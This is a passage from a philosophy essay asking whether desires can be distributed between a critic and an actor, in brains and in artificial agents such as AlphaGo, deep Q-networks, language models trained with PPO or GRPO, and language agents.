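Philosophers who treat mental states as natural kinds might also abandon the idea that desire is a single thing. Pober describes how Paul Griffiths reached a similar conclusion about emotion, because some emotions depend on automatic programs and others on higher thought. Emotion would then be like jade, which turned out to be two minerals. The analogy doesn't fit a clean actor-critic division very well, since a piece of jade is one mineral or the other, whereas each distributed desire would involve both a critic and an actor. Water is a closer match, because every molecule contains both hydrogen and oxygen. The division between habitual and goal-directed choice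 is more like jade, since some of what a person does depends on one system and some on the other, so it gives more reason to doubt that desire is a single thing.

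## Whether the human case carries over to artificial agents

Even if human desire doesn't divide neatly between a critic and an actor, separate parts of the brain may still jointly realize some desires. That would be enough for a *parity argument*, which holds people and machines to the same standard:

1. People have desires.
2. Separate systems in the brain jointly realize at least some of those desires.
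3. So a desire can exist even though no single system realizes it.
4. So the separation between an artificial agent's critic and its actor isn't enough, by itself, to show that the agent has no desires.

The argument is strongest in this form because it assumes so little. It doesn't require the ventral striatum to be a critic or the machine to learn as the brain does. It would work equally well with a division between the cortex and the reward system, provided both were part of the desire. Anyone who accepts the second step but denies that the machine has desires must point to some other difference, such as a lack of beliefs or consciousness.

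How closely the parts are connected might be such a difference. The ventral and dorsal striatum both receive signals from the cortex and work within the same fraction of a second. If a critic and an actor ran on different computers and exchanged one number a day, we could learn little about them from the human case. But some artificial agents are less divided than the brain. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), a study of training without a critic, notes that the actor and critic may share parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does. In a common arrangement, one large network processes the input, and two small output layers turn the result into a policy and a value. The shared network then supplies both layers, roughly as the cortex supplies both parts of the striatum, so it is easier to see how the prediction and the preference could concern the same thing.

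The conclusion is only that being distributed doesn't prevent a state from being a desire. It doesn't follow that artificial actor-critic agents have distributed desires, just as the fact that two people can own a house together doesn't mean that any two people who share a house own it. To establish that an artificial agent has distributed desires, we'd have to show that its critic and actor play the roles that matter to desire, and that the agent lacks nothing else that desire requires.

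### The same names on both sides

The terms "actor" and "critic" are used for both brains and artificial agents because neuroscientists took them from machine learning. The shared names therefore aren't independent evidence of a shared role. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Anderson described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and they called one of its two components a critic. Twelve years later, Barto co-authored the striosome model. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that concepts and algorithms from reinforcement learning are now widely used to explain how people and animals learn values and select actions.

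Recordings and the effects of brain damage are evidence because they show what a region does, whatever anyone calls it. Cells in the ventral striatum resemble a critic in that they learn what cues predict, but their activity also affects behaviour directly. When results didn't fit the textbook critic, researchers often kept the name and changed the description, proposing critics that consult a model, store a spread of predictions, or extend over several regions. Each proposal may be reasonable, but "critic" now covers so many arrangements that we learn little about whether a brain and a machine work alike from finding one in both.

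An attempt to reach the stronger conclusion shows how the names can mislead. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* applies the reward-based theory of desire to a program that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart in one of two directions. The program's critic estimates the reward for each direction, and its actor is more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate. The program then uses the prediction error to correct the estimate. Drawing on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, Tan argues that this error signal represents the difference between actual and expected reward, because it reliably tracks that difference and the program uses it to improve. Tan concludes that the program can treat something as a reward, and so can plausibly have desires on the reward-based theory.

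Unlike a textbook critic, Tan's critic makes an estimate for each action and passes it directly to the actor. This makes the program closer to a Q-learner whose parts have actor-critic names. If the program has desires, they might not be distributed between predicting and choosing.

It's also unclear what the program would desire. On the reward-based theory, to want the pole to stay upright is to represent it as upright in a way that makes its being upright a reward. Representing the size of an error is different from representing an upright pole. In Tan's description, the critic computes the reward from the new state of the cart and pole, so the source of the reward is at least inside the program. Usually, though, the simulated environment awards a point for every moment the pole stays up, and the agent receives only the number. A person's brain, by contrast, determines for itself which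 perceptions and thoughts count as rewards.

### Three designs for using a value estimate

Whether an artificial agent could have a distributed desire depends partly on what happens to its value estimates once training ends.

Developers often train an actor and a critic together and then deploy only the actor. The deployed agent computes no state values or prediction errors. The hypothetical rat with a silenced critic could keep a standing desire because the critic's connections were still in place, but the deployed agent has nothing comparable. Its developer may keep the critic in a file, but it is hard to count a file the agent can't read as part of the agent's mind.

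The critic's prediction errors shaped the policy during training, and if the two shared a network, training the critic also shaped layers that the policy still uses. But the critic itself is no longer part of the agent, so if this agent has a desire, the policy alone realizes it.

When the Go program AlphaGo plays, its policy network suggests promising moves, a search explores what could follow, and its value network estimates how likely the resulting positions are to lead to a win. Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, but the search finds that A leads to positions with a 45% chance of winning and B to positions with a 55% chance. With enough search, the program will choose B over A, although its policy network gave A the higher probability. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the slides for a talk, that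 these evaluations affect AlphaGo's choices without any reward signal or further learning.

AlphaGo's design is the best of the three for a distributed desire, because prediction and policy both contribute to the move it makes now. It is more like an animal directly attracted by a cue than a textbook actor-critic. AlphaGo nearly reverses the textbook arrangement, because its designers trained the policy network largely without the value network, and the value network mainly helps to choose moves.

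Even AlphaGo may not meet the condition that neither part is enough for the desire by itself, because its policy network can pick moves without the value network, though it plays less well. If a disposition to make winning moves is enough for wanting to win, the policy network arguably has the desire and the value network merely helps to satisfy it. The case for including both is stronger if wanting to win also requires some assessment of how the game is going.

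A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, and it has no separate actor. Butlin describes the version that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, with the screen's pixels as input and the game score as reward. It learned each game separately and lost its ability at one when trained on another. Like any Q-learner, a DQN uses the same values to predict reward and to choose actions, so its desires wouldn't be distributed between a critic and an actor.

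| Design | What value estimates do during use | Where a desire could be |
|---|---|---|
| Policy deployed without its critic | Nothing, because the critic is absent | The policy alone |
| AlphaGo | Help to select moves, together with the policy | Possibly both networks together |
| Deep Q-network | Determine the action | One network of action values |

Some actor-critic agents keep learning while in use. The critic in such an agent never selects an action, but it can still correct the actor when things go badly. On a view like Railton's, where desire includes learning from disappointment, the agent is a reasonable candidate for having a distributed desire. It stops being a candidate once its developer switches off learning and removes the critic, even if its next thousand actions are the same as they would have been otherwise.

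### Critics in language-model training

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of the model's answers are better, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores new answers, and those scores serve as rewards.

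*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, as the principal reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO uses a lot of memory. According to *Learning Without Critics?*, it typically needs four models in memory: the actor, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference policy that keeps the actor from changing too much. The critic is often as large as the language model itself, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

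Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and the two correct ones receive a reward of 1 while the other six receive 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the two correct ones.

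If the model solves this problem a quarter of the time, an accurate critic would also have predicted 0.25. *GRPO-λ* (2025) explains that the group's average replaces the critic's estimate at the start of an answer, and that a reasonably accurate critic is hard to train for a language model. Developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, which learned to score answers, not to predict how well the current policy will do. Using the group average avoids having to train a critic, but it provides only one value for the whole question, while a critic can produce a new estimate after every word. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, even the words of a mistaken step in an answer that ended up correct.

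*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. Even if this counts as a hidden critic, it would be a poor candidate for half of a desire, because the training program calculates the average reward from each new group of answers and doesn't store it as a prediction for the next time the question comes up.

The choice of method seems to depend on the kind of training. *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for training large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. The nearest thing to a count is a list of nine openly available training results in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Six used GRPO, one used another method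 without a critic, and two used PPO. But the list includes only models trained on maths problems, which the researchers chose as comparisons for their own experiments, so it doesn't show how often the leading companies train their commercial models with a critic.

Some research on reasoning still uses learned critics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes a method called VAPO, which returns to a value model for long chains of reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), researchers trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle for 250 steps each with PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't. PPO reached a reward score of 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747, so leaving out the critic made little difference there. It may matter more in standard reinforcement learning, where the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions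 led to a reward. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* cites evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic in that setting.

Some training has neither a critic nor a reinforcement learning phase. With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust the language model directly to favour the answers that people preferred.

The choice between PPO and GRPO matters less for the theory of desire than it might seem. Someone who chats with a language model is ordinarily using only the policy, even if a critic helped to train it. Suppose two models answer every question identically, but one was trained with PPO, which uses a critic, and the other with GRPO, which does not. It would be strange to say that only the first has distributed desires, because its critic is no longer there.

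### Agency, feelings and values

Philosophers who write about reinforcement learning agents mostly ask related but different questions. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense, while image classifiers are not. A classifier learns to label pictures, but its labels don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system's actions affect what it encounters later, and it learns to exploit this, for instance by making a move that brings no immediate reward but leads to a high score. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

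Neither claim depends on separating an actor from a critic. Butlin's main example of a minimal agent is the DQN, which has only one store. The critic still matters indirectly on his account, because he thinks having a goal requires a certain history of learning. The critic that trained a policy could therefore help explain what the policy's goal is, even if the critic is now gone. But being part of the goal's history wouldn't make the critic part of its realizer.

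Butlin's talk is about valenced experience, which feels good or bad, not about desire. He suggests that such an experience evaluates something, such as a current or imagined state, and motivates a suitable response, perhaps by causing the system to learn. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the evaluation must feed into further thought instead of directly causing an action. The experience must also be conscious, which he treats as a separate question.

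On these conditions, AlphaGo's value network is a candidate because its evaluations feed into the search. A DQN's outputs are less promising. They come at the end of the process of evaluating actions, so Butlin thinks they are more like feelings of motivation. Reward often comes too late to affect how a network processes an input, because in ordinary model-free training it changes the network's connections only after the network has produced its output.

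These verdicts don't transfer directly to desire. If a DQN's outputs are more like motivation than pleasure, that is a reason to treat them as desires on an action-based theory. A critic used only in training might meet Butlin's condition about motivating a response, because its evaluations cause learning, but it would fail the simplest action-based test of desire. A machine's best candidate for a feeling and its best candidate for a desire could therefore be different parts.

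Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, identify human values with a critic's estimates of future reward. They hope that an AI system with a separate critic would be easier to align, because developers could inspect or edit its values in one place. Others object that some values are stored in the actor. Heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet people who have never taken it generally don't want it. The objectors argue that these people's actors have learned over a lifetime to avoid the drug, and that someone who looked only at the reward system would miss this.

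The heroin example shows that a person's desires can differ from what would reward them, but not that they differ from what the critic *predicts*. The critic of someone who has never taken heroin may have learned from other experiences to predict misery. Defenders of the first view can also say that when people imagine becoming addicted, the critic evaluates the imagined outcome and that evaluation steers them away. A better objection would be a case in which the critic predicts a good result and the actor still avoids it, like the rat that keeps walking to the red corner while its critic predicts more reward in the blue one.

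Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI that might learn as the brain does, gives a clearer account of where an artificial agent's desires could be. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares an agent that plans with a model of the world to a person with a simple-minded demon that keeps editing her desires. The demon stands for the learning rule. If her desire for an outcome is 10 points and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers her desire for whatever she was thinking about at the time. The agent's desires are its learned estimates of reward, which it uses to choose between plans.

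Byrnes counts as a desire anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it could do either and is considering both, including a craving for another cigarette. But he means something that exists in the agent's algorithm, not just a convenient description of its behaviour. He also separates desire from reward, since an agent can plan to bring about things it has learned to value without planning to increase the reward signal.

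His agent has two learned estimates, one for the reward at the next step and one for all the reward after that. Suppose it compares three plans:

| Plan | Next reward | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first estimate alone favours B and the second alone favours C, but the agent adds them and so chooses A. Unlike the advantage learner, Byrnes's agent needs the sum to choose. So if a representation of value is a desire, Byrnes's agent is a better example of one desire in two stores. But both stores hold predictions, and the part that searches for plans isn't one of them. An artificial agent's desires might therefore be distributed without being divided between a critic and an actor.

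### Applying a theory of desire directly

This reasoning about Byrnes's agent didn't rely on any facts about the brain. If a theory defines desire by its role, we can look for that role in a machine. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do this for *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files for memories, goals and plans. One such agent lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and its starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

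Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories of belief and desire imply that agents like this have both. The best candidate for the desire is a sentence in the agent's memory that records the goal. The sentence can be true or false of the world, and it affects what the agent does. They don't mention a critic either, and their conclusion would hold even if human desires turned out to be located in a single group of cells.

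A language agent might have another kind of distributed desire, one that depends on both a sentence about a party and the language model that reads it. The sentence has no effect until the model reads it, and without the sentence the model has no particular tendency to pursue a party. But deleting the sentence would remove this desire and leave the others, whereas damaging the model would affect everything the agent does. The sentence is therefore a better candidate than the model for the core realizer, with the model as part of the total realizer.

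Facts about the brain can still help to test theories of desire. If a theory implied that nothing distributed could be a desire, and neuroscientists showed that people's desires are distributed, we would have good reason to reject the theory, because people clearly want things. A critic of machine desire could then no longer rely on it. This argument doesn't require showing that any machine closely resembles a brain, because it uses the human case to test a general theory of desire.

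Close resemblance to humans does matter to *psychofunctionalists*, who define mental states by the roles they play in a scientific theory of human cognition. On their view, the discoveries about the striatum could become part of the definition of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have desires, because the agents' internal workings differ so much from ours.

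The same problem arises for an artificial actor-critic. Many machines would qualify if the scientific theory required only that one part predict reward and another select actions. The experiments suggest a more complicated theory, with cues that attract an animal directly, separate systems for habits and goals, and dopamine signals that differ between regions. A policy running without its critic would match little of this, and AlphaGo would match only some of it. A psychofunctionalist could ignore the finer details and count more machines, but would then have to explain why the division between critic and actor matters to desire when those details don't.
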